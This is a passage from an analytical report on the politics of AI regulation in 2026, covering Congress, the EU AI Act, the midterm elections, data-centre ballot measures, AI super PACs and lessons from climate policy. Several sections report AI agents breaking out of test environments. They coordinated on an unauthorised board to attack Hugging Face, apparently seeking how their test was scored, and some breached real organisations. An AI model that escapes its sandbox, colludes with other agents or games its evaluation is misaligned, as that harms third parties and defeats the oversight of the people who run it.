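Other Republicans took the incidents more seriously. Three of them joined seven Democrats in a letter dated 15 September that asked House leaders to advance AI legislation immediately. They wrote that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* notes that Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" the day before, and that the House was about to recess until after the elections. Johnson cancelled the final day of votes, so the recess began a day early.

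In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have also proposed letting victims of hacks by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Crowell & Moring list several other cross-party proposals, but many of the strictest bills have only Democratic or left-wing sponsors. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, for example, want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Wiener, who wrote California's bills, will join the House in January.

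A new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, tries to keep the subject open to both parties. It began on 19 November, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. A caucus is an informal group of legislators and cannot approve bills. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) calls it the first in Congress to focus on both AI safety and innovation. Its members plan to draft bills and to quickly gather developers, officials and outside experts when an AI system causes a security incident.

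Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the caucus's 26 founding members and considers that notable, given the White House's position. The seven are only about 3% of House Republicans, but the caucus gives Republicans who are worried about AI a place to work on the issue without joining a Democratic campaign.

How legislators define the problem still changes who supports action. Johnson was reluctant to write safety rules for American developers, yet by late November both he and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, supported adding limits on AI chip exports to the defence bill. Restricting China's access to chips fits what Republicans already believe about China. The limits also bind AI companies, but do not require them to test their own models.

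Data centres have also brought the parties together. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for households against the cost of supplying power to data centres. The bill is far closer to becoming law than the FRONTIER Act, but it would do nothing about a model escaping control. Leicht's prediction that public attention would favour the wrong AI laws looks fairly accurate here, although a law on electricity costs would not prevent Congress from also passing one on AI safety.

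### Europe's law and its delay

The European Union passed a broad, binding AI law before any American legislature did. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, when few voters followed the subject. ChatGPT became famous during the negotiations, and legislators then added duties for makers of general-purpose models. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the main groups of the centre-left and centre-right.

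The law's duties were set to take effect in stages. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had complained about costs, and the technical standards they needed in order to comply were late.

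From December 2026, the same amending law bans AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Europe thus postponed complicated duties that few voters could describe and added a simple ban on a harm that had been in the news. This resembles what Downs and Leicht would expect public attention to produce. It also differs from a partisan repeal, because most of the Act is still law and Europe's mainstream parties still support having one.

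Europe's experience suggests that low polarisation is not enough to protect a law. Broad majorities passed the AI Act and were then willing to delay it once industry objected. Colorado's Democrats did much the same to their own law while they were still in power.

### What came before binding law

The table compares these measures. The attention ratings are judgements about news coverage at the time, and "low" means that few people outside politics and the industry would have heard of the measure.

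| Measure | Attention | Party split | Legal force | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | High for a state bill | Democrats divided | Would have bound developers | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Moderate | Democratic majorities passed it | Binding, with fines | In force |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Moderate | Republicans divided | Would have blocked state laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
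| Executive order, December 2025 | Moderate | Democrats opposed, Republicans divided | Binds federal agencies only | Stalled in court by June 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Moderate | Small in the legislature | Binding, with fines | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Low, then moderate | Mostly Democratic support | Binding | Legislature postponed it, then rewrote it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Low | Democratic-controlled state | Binding | Joined the state frontier laws by June 2026 |
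| California SB 813, 2025 | Low | Little sign of one | Voluntary certification | Did not pass in 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | High | Republican president signed it | None | Companies signed it |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Low, then higher | Small at first, now growing | Would bind large developers | Trahan is rewriting it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | High at the end of talks | Small | Binding, with fines | In force, with some duties delayed |

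Public attention to AI rose before California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws, but all three states had Democratic governors and legislative majorities. Congress responded to the same rise in attention with letters, investigations and a caucus, but passed no statute. Party control and the number of votes needed to pass a bill explain that difference better than attention does.

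Public attention may not have caused the state laws either. AI systems became much more capable between 2022 and 2026, which would have worried legislators even if voters had not noticed. Some bills, such as SB 1047, drew attention because companies were already fighting them.

There is more evidence that industry opposition weakened the laws. SB 53 required less of developers than SB 1047, New York cut its fines, and Colorado and the EU postponed obligations that companies disliked. Most of these concessions came from private negotiation or technical revision, where Culpepper expects business to do well. Public attention might have limited them, but this is hard to test because no legislature passed the same law under different levels of attention.

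The attack on Hugging Face is a better test because no legislator planned it. Over the next four months, the number of co-sponsors of the FRONTIER Act roughly doubled and the bill kept support from both parties, but it did not get a floor vote. Its Democratic author started to prepare a version without her Republican partner only after an election had given her party control of the House. The attack may therefore have brought the parties closer, and the election may have pushed them apart again. The House was also in recess for most of those months, so the attention had little time to have an effect. A hearing in the new Congress would be a fairer test, particularly if some of the seven Republicans in the caucus sponsor a bill of their own.

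## AI incidents, data centres and money in the 2026 US elections

Congress did little in the months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but candidates were campaigning. The elections of 3 November 2026 therefore show how American voters and politicians behaved once AI had become a prominent issue. They are an imperfect test, because prices were also rising, the country had gone to war with Iran and the president was unpopular.

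### The incidents of the summer

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face in mid-July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

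On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

These were focusing events about loss of control, the danger that had done worst in message tests. But few voters can have noticed any effect on their own lives. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit attributes the year's growing concern about AI to both the hacks and a backlash against data centres. The backlash is much easier to find in the election results.

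### Why towns voted against data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that run AI models and other online services. The usual complaints are that they use a lot of water, electricity and land, and that their cooling systems are noisy (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But they also bring investment, some jobs and property tax revenue. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the opposition back to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

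People's main complaint about data centres depends on how pollsters ask. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published by Talking Points Memo (2026), reports an August survey that asked 1,000 Americans to explain their views in their own words. Of these, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its makers, and only 10% utility bills. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports an October survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, paid for by OpenAI, in which higher electricity bills came first with 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid with 15% each, and water use with 13%.

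Lundry also tracked 47 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 46. Other trackers counted 40 wins in 41 measures. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but residents still overturned all four rezonings, with about 80% of the vote. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

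| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on having data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on procedure that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Bond for developers who want a tax break | 1 | 87% |

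The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters opposed requiring an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Voters were most eager to stop something they could picture. Stockton University found the same in New Jersey, where voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationwide, but 65% opposed one in their own town.

These landslides come from a small and unusual set of places. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, compared with more than 4.3 million in Ohio's Senate race alone. Mother Jones reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they tended to appear where opponents had already organised. Opposition extended beyond those places, though. In both the NBC and CBS national exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

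### Two networks of AI money

Two networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, tried to influence who would write AI rules. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

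Public First wants stricter safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that the money not be used for elections. Both networks therefore have backers who build frontier AI.

Press reports give very different totals for the spending because they count different things.

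| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries, from federal records | Sledge |

The top two rows add up to at least $117 million, well above the $79 million in the third row. Part of the difference is that Leading the Future also spent on state races, including more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship. Public First's own count may also include money that the tracker behind the $79 million leaves out. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, which combines AI money with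 the cryptocurrency industry's.

By the time of the Bloomberg report, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed had won, as had 10 of the 17 whom Public First backed. These win rates are a poor guide to influence, because Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. A group that backed 40 certain winners and lost seven of eight close races would also have a record of 41 out of 48. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

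Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The winners backed by Public First included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The most expensive fight between the two networks was the June primary for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries.

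Bores finished second, although his side spent nearly twice as much as the other side. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future defeated Bores, who wrote a law it disliked, but the nominee did not share its views either.

Its spending might still have frightened other legislators. Super PACs of this kind copy one that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, and they try to make an example of their opponents. A state senator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill would have noticed $8 million of hostile advertising. But the race also mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October, the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from it, and OpenAI's chief executive,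 Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The primary took place before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show how the incidents affected voters.

### The Senate race in South Carolina

Donald Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and its Senate seat had looked safe for the sitting Republican, Darline Graham. When the race tightened in the final weeks, Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, began spending to support her. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the total at $4.8 million, while White and Bloomberg put it at about $4.1 million, perhaps because they used earlier filings.

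The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", promised phone-free schools and more protection for children online, and won. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First, concluded that supporting data centres can't help a candidate.

The race is decent evidence that a few million dollars from the AI industry could not save a candidate with an unpopular position in a bad year for Republicans. It does not show that Graham lost because of that position. Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas, and a Republican without AI money might have lost in South Carolina too.

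### How many voters AI moved

In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, which gives the widely quoted 56%. The question combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about power bills and voters afraid of losing control of AI would have been counted together. Government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) all scored higher.

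Asking about an issue by name also tends to exaggerate its importance, as a split-sample experiment by TrueDot.ai shows. It asked half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% reported an influence. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points in samples this size, so nearly all of the 24-point gap came from the wording.

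If NBC's question inflated its result in the same proportion, the true figure would be 56 × 33/57, or about 32%. This is a rough guess because the two polls asked different questions, but it is not far from the AP Voter Poll, in which about a quarter of voters called AI a crucial factor (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows*, 2026). When TrueDot.ai made people pick one issue, only 3% chose data centres, ranking them 14th of 15. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but NBC's own October poll also found 3% (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026).

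What voters thought of AI was much clearer than how much AI affected their votes. Two-thirds told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, as did about six in ten in the AP Voter Poll.

### A mandate or a national swing

Some Democrats took the result as a mandate to regulate. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House, called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Democrats who attacked data centres did win prominent races. Sherrod Brown called Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centres and unseated the governor, Greg Abbott.

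In the August survey published by Talking Points Memo, 48% of people who opposed data centres in their communities planned to vote Democratic for the House and 25% planned to vote Republican. Opposition still predicted a Democratic vote after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. But people who disliked Trump's handling of prices might have been more likely both to oppose data centres and to plan to vote Democratic, and the adjustments would not fully account for that.

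The case for a national swing is stronger. Lundry concludes that this was "an affordability election", in which data centres were the part of the problem people could see and vote against. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, whose policies on tariffs, immigration enforcement and Iran most voters rejected. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in the NBC exit poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration. A Democratic advantage on data centres is therefore less impressive than it would be in a year when the parties were evenly matched.

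CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that a majority of self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, but that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates.

The 3% of voters who put data centres first could have moved the margin by 3 points if they would otherwise have split evenly between the parties but all voted Democratic because of the issue. Democrats would have gained 1.5 points and Republicans would have lost 1.5. That shift could decide a race slightly closer than Ohio's, but it is only a quarter of James Talarico's 12-point win in the Texas Senate race. The true effect could be larger in a state like Ohio, where both parties argued about data centres for months, or smaller if many of the 3% were already Democrats.

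By contrast, Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message. A better test would compare the swing in towns that faced a proposed data centre with the swing in similar towns nearby.

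So the election gives Democrats a reason to act on AI and Republicans a reason to fear being seen as the industry's friends, but it does not show that voters chose a Congress in order to regulate AI.

### From power bills to catastrophic risk

Anger about data centres could still help win support for rules on frontier AI if people see the buildings as a symbol of the technology. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that they do. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, he says the buildings stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, energy prices and the power of technology billionaires. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.

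That connection could run in either direction, since a family that blames AI for its electricity bill might start to dislike AI in general. But disliking AI is very different from demanding safety audits. In August, the month after the attack on Hugging Face, only 13% of the people surveyed gave distrust of AI or its makers as their reason for opposing data centres, and they did not necessarily mean catastrophic risk.

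The ballot results also suggest that the energy of a fight over a 200-acre data centre site may not carry over to frontier AI bills. These bills mostly set procedures, such as testing, auditing and reporting, and the ballot measures about procedure barely won. However, five small-town votes can't settle how people would react to a federal testing law, which has majority support in polls.

Organisations are already telling Congress what the vote meant. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, wants technology companies to pay for the power and grid connections they need, build new clean energy and give communities a say over projects, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). These demands do not include testing AI models.

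Local bans might slow AI development by making computing capacity scarcer, which some people worried about catastrophe would welcome. But Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites analysts who think projects might move to other states, and who expect tighter oversight more than broad bans.

A few politicians do link the subjects. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own creation could cause human extinction. He made catastrophic risk part of an argument about wealth and power that voters already found persuasive. This may also make the risk sound like a left-wing concern.

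### Whether the Democrats now own the issue

Opposition to data centres grew by about the same amount in both parties. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed having one in their community, a gap of 24 points. In the CBS exit poll, the shares were 87% and 62%, a gap of 25 points. The size of the rise is uncertain because the August survey covered all adults and the exit poll only voters, but there is no sign that the campaign drove the parties' supporters apart on this question.

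Trust in the parties moved much more. The advocacy group Climate Power, which commissioned Hart Research to survey voters in battleground districts, reports that neither party had an advantage on data centres in August and that Democrats led by 21 points on election day. The national mood probably explains some of the shift, and advertising may explain some too. Campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on advertisements mentioning AI data centres, of which Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million.

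Voters can therefore agree more about an issue even as it becomes associated with one party. The danger for AI rules is that Republican politicians will then see any AI bill as a Democratic victory. At least one advertisement has already encouraged this view. White reports that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran it in the Kansas Senate race. It praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two prominent left-wing politicians, would try to regulate it for their own benefit. The group spent only $81,000 there and its candidate lost, but a better-funded version might work in a Republican primary.

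The election also removed some possible allies. Stan reports that most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost. Those who remain are more likely to hold safe seats, so they have less reason to court voters who dislike data centres and more reason to worry about a challenger loyal to Trump.

But Republicans could also move towards the public's position. Abbott had promised to make Texas the centre of AI development, but he stopped issuing new data centre permits before the election. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only". The reversal did not save Abbott, but it shows how quickly a Republican can change position on AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Carson, who leads Public First with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, expects politicians from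 both parties to be critical of technology by 2028.

The next local votes are due in Arkansas on 1 December and North Dakota on 15 December. Both states usually vote Republican, so the results will be an early sign of whether Republicans still want restrictions after a campaign in which Democrats spent heavily on the issue.

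## Which climate lessons transfer to AI

Campaigners for AI rules often draw on climate policy, mostly as a warning. A climate lesson applies to AI only if the conditions that made it true for climate also hold for AI, and this is easier to check for some lessons than others. For example, it is fairly clear who would pay for an AI safety law, but nobody knows how two governments would behave if each thought the other was about to build a system that would give it a decisive advantage.

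### Whether companies will manufacture doubt

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) whether AI companies would copy the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, tobacco companies told officials and the public that the science on cancer was unsettled and regulation would be premature. Fossil-fuel companies later said much the same about global warming. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans), which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose.

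This lesson carries over only if AI companies stand to lose money from regulation and can effectively prevent it by casting doubt on the danger. In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism. Sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and mostly argued in a civil, scholarly way. He expected more politicised scepticism if the technology became very profitable, and thought it would work even better for AI companies than it had for tobacco or oil companies.

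One of his reasons was that the people who know most about AI often work for the companies that would be regulated, as if tobacco growers had studied whether tobacco causes cancer. Many computer scientists also distrusted grand predictions about AI, because earlier ones had failed and the field had lost funding as a result. Doubts about superintelligence are harder to settle than doubts about climate change, because climate projections rest on fairly simple physics and no such physics exists for intelligence. Some of the companies, such as Google and Facebook, also run the services where people get their information.

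The motive is now much stronger, but the AI companies have not behaved as the tobacco firms did. At least one has asked for national regulation while its chief executive warned that its product might kill everyone, which no tobacco company did. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry co-ordination on the pace of progress, and global co-operation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

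Baum foresaw that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar criticism, though the usual complaint is that risks are denied. It argues that stories about superintelligence deliberately serve political ends, and that governments have focused on speculative future systems. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that such stories make the public less worried about present harms, but this may not hold for legislators, who have less time to spare than survey respondents.

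A better test of sincerity is whether a company accepts burdens. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI then promised to match it. But OpenAI's president is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation. A company can sincerely support "regulation" while its executives spend millions opposing the people who write it.

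AI companies and their allies are therefore more likely to spread doubt about the remedy than about the danger. They can argue that a bill covers the wrong models, that fifty state laws would be unworkable, or that China will win. These claims may be right, which makes them harder to dismiss than claims that cigarettes are harmless. They might also persuade people, since the balanced speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment made people slightly less willing to sign a petition. Denial can also come from outside the industry, as it did when President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax".

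The lesson holds in part. Companies have a motive to deny the danger, but the most prominent ones have said too much about it to deny it together. Baum's *October Newsletter* describes his follow-up paper, which recommends preventing misinformation about superintelligence from spreading because people find it hard to unlearn. Campaigners would need to apply this carefully, since many people who doubt that superintelligence is coming have no financial stake in saying so, and Baum allows that they may be right.

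### Whether remedies will split the parties

Climate policy asked a lot of ordinary people. Americans emit nearly 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, so a tax of $50 a tonne would cost roughly $700 a person before any rebate. By contrast, if ten AI developers each spent $50 million a year on outside audits and passed on the whole cost, it would come to about $1.50 a person. (The audit figures are invented, but they could be ten times too low without changing the comparison much.)

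Testing and auditing rules could divide the parties even if they add little to household bills, because people also object to remedies on principle. Republican state legislators are warier of formal AI regulation than Democratic ones, and Republican voters are keener than Democratic voters to act without other countries. The solution-aversion experiments suggest that disliking a remedy on principle can affect whether people believe in the danger at all.

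The evidence from AI is better than the evidence from climate, where dislike of cap and trade could not explain when Republican leaders turned against it. With AI, the partisan gap varies with the proposal, and is much wider on international co-ordination than on strict regulation. Different wording may explain some of this, but Idaho's bill on bail software also won unanimous support only after its sponsors dropped the requirement about bias. The House leaders of both parties support tighter limits on chip exports.

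A halt to frontier development would face more opposition than an audit because it would cost investors a great deal and deprive everyone else of promised benefits. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has worked on climate change for most of their career, points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Republicans could easily describe a halt as surrender to China, and some Democrats from technology districts would dislike it too.

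The essay also describes how climate campaigners neglected adaptation, or preparing for warming instead of preventing it. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness", and for years many campaigners treated any discussion of sea walls as defeatism. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, who argue that societies should adapt to advanced AI as well, because controlling who builds it gets harder as the number of developers grows.

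For AI, adaptation might mean stronger defences for hospitals' computers and faster detection of new diseases. Neither party has much reason to oppose these measures, and they would be useful whichever companies led AI development. They would not help much against an AI system that humans could no longer control, so they are a poor replacement for rules on developers. But a campaign that offers them alongside such rules lets sceptical Republicans take the risk seriously without first agreeing to a new federal agency.

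This lesson holds for AI, where the choice of remedy also affects how far the parties split. So far, though, attitudes to government and foreign policy have divided them more than the cost has.

### Whether scientific assessment can build agreement

In 1988 the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises research for governments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts six main reports in 37 years and notes their close ties to international negotiations. Scientists write the long reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Because governments approve the wording, they can't easily claim later that they never accepted the findings.

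An IPCC report takes five to seven years, and governments can press for milder wording. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which records a workshop of specialists, the IPCC's reports have historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. The participants expected developers' commercial interests and rivalry between countries to put similar pressure on any equivalent body for AI.

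The IPCC did not persuade American voters. Its scientists grew steadily more certain while the partisan gap on climate widened to more than 50 points. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes years of messages about 97% of scientists agreeing, which were meant to inform people in the hope that they would then put pressure on governments. Baum cites research finding that people accept the science more readily when they think scientists agree. Both could be right if such messages change beliefs slightly but have almost no effect on votes.

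So the lesson from climate is narrow. Shared assessments help governments negotiate, but this depends on experts converging and on governments trusting the people who write the reports.

Britain launched the first of the two main AI assessments at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and put the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in charge. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the UK government's page on the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* dates the first full edition to January 2025. Advisers from 30 countries commented on the interim draft, but Bengio had the final say. The Irish adviser added a dissent calling the draft's tone "excessively negative". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* stressed that experts disagreed about what AI could already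 do, as well as the chance of extreme risks.

That disagreement is much deeper than the one among climate scientists, who argue about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause but agree on how much is in the air. AI companies keep much of the comparable information private.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for a term that began on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against. The UN's record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, quotes the American representative calling the panel a "significant overreach". Two members are American and two are Chinese, but all serve as individuals.

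Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to copy the IPCC by involving governments in the drafting, and to leave a faster technical report to another body. They feared that a UN report written only by scientists would water down the discussion of risk and still fail to commit governments to the findings. The UN chose an arrangement close to this one.

The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, has at least been quick. It published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months into its term. The fear that its findings would be watered down looks exaggerated so far, since the report says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking and that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophe. But it claims only "broad consensus" among the members, and no government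 has agreed to any of its text. Two weeks later, Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, which any assessment of loss of control would now have to discuss. The panel plans short briefs on such developments. Its next annual report should be ready for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's page on the *Preliminary Report*.

The lesson holds in part. Annual reports can give governments a common account of what AI systems do, which would help in any negotiation. But they are unlikely to settle how probable a catastrophe is, and the United States, which has the most influence over frontier AI, has rejected the UN as their source. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes that a leading machine-learning conference do part of this work. That might avoid American objections to the UN, but it would raise Baum's worry about experts who work for the companies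 concerned.

### Whether AI rules can create their own supporters

After climate legislation failed in 2010, many climate advocates concluded that laws should create businesses that would later defend them. Unlike a citizen with a mild preference for clean air, a wind-farm owner will notice at once if Congress cancels a subsidy. This strategy has had mixed results even for climate. The HFC law survived with the chemical industry's support, but local investment did not save many of the clean-energy tax credits.

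An AI law could support businesses in the same way if it gave them steady income that they would lose if the law were repealed, and if they were large enough for politicians to notice. Auditors are the obvious candidates, because the June 2026 federal draft would have given them regular work.

AI auditing would probably employ too few people to gain the political support that solar and wind have. If ten developers each spent $50 million a year on audits, the $500 million total would support about 2,000 jobs at $250,000 each, probably most of them in San Francisco, Washington and New York. American solar and wind companies employ several hundred thousand people, including many in Republican states. A senator from Iowa, who has to consider the wind industry, would have little reason to consider AI auditors.

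Auditors also depend on the companies they audit for business. They would want Congress to keep the audit requirement, but they might not want it to make audits harder to pass, because a developer could switch to a more lenient auditor. Financial auditing offers a reasonable precedent for a frontier AI law. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made large listed companies pay for outside audits of their financial controls. Accountancy firms profited from this. Congress later exempted many smaller companies but kept the requirement for large ones, though nobody can say how much of its survival is due to accountants.

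Clean energy had the further advantage that it could take customers from the coal industry as its prices fell, because solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity. Safety audits can't take customers from AI developers in this way, because an audit doesn't write software or answer questions. Safety companies would gain more influence if they sold something developers wanted anyway, such as a tool that stops an agent from leaving its test environment. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, could remove much of the danger. If he is right, there may be a market for such products, though the UN panel's view that reliable methods of control are lacking suggests that the market would be smaller.

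Insurers, cybersecurity firms and developers that already pay for tests could join the auditors in defending the rules. A developer that supports a rule because its rivals would struggle to meet it is an awkward ally, but DuPont backed limits on CFCs for the same kind of reason. This lesson does not yet transfer to AI, because the businesses that would profit from frontier AI rules are too small to defend them. A law that relied on their support would be vulnerable as soon as a hostile majority took power.

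### Whether governments can put a price on the harm

Economists like a carbon tax because it makes polluters pay for damage they would otherwise ignore. The tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm wherever it comes from, so an official only needs to count the tonnes and multiply by a single rate.

Governments have never agreed on the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials in Trump's first administration put the damage from a tonne as low as $1, while Biden's Environmental Protection Agency put it at about $190. Voters can also turn against a carbon price. From 2019, Canada's federal government returned about 90% of the proceeds of its fuel tax to households, much as Skocpol had proposed for the United States, but the charge became so unpopular that a Liberal prime minister abolished it for consumers in 2025.

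AI risk has no unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of carbon. The closest is the amount of computing power used to train a model. Officials could measure this fairly easily, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, but the same amount of computing can produce very different risks.

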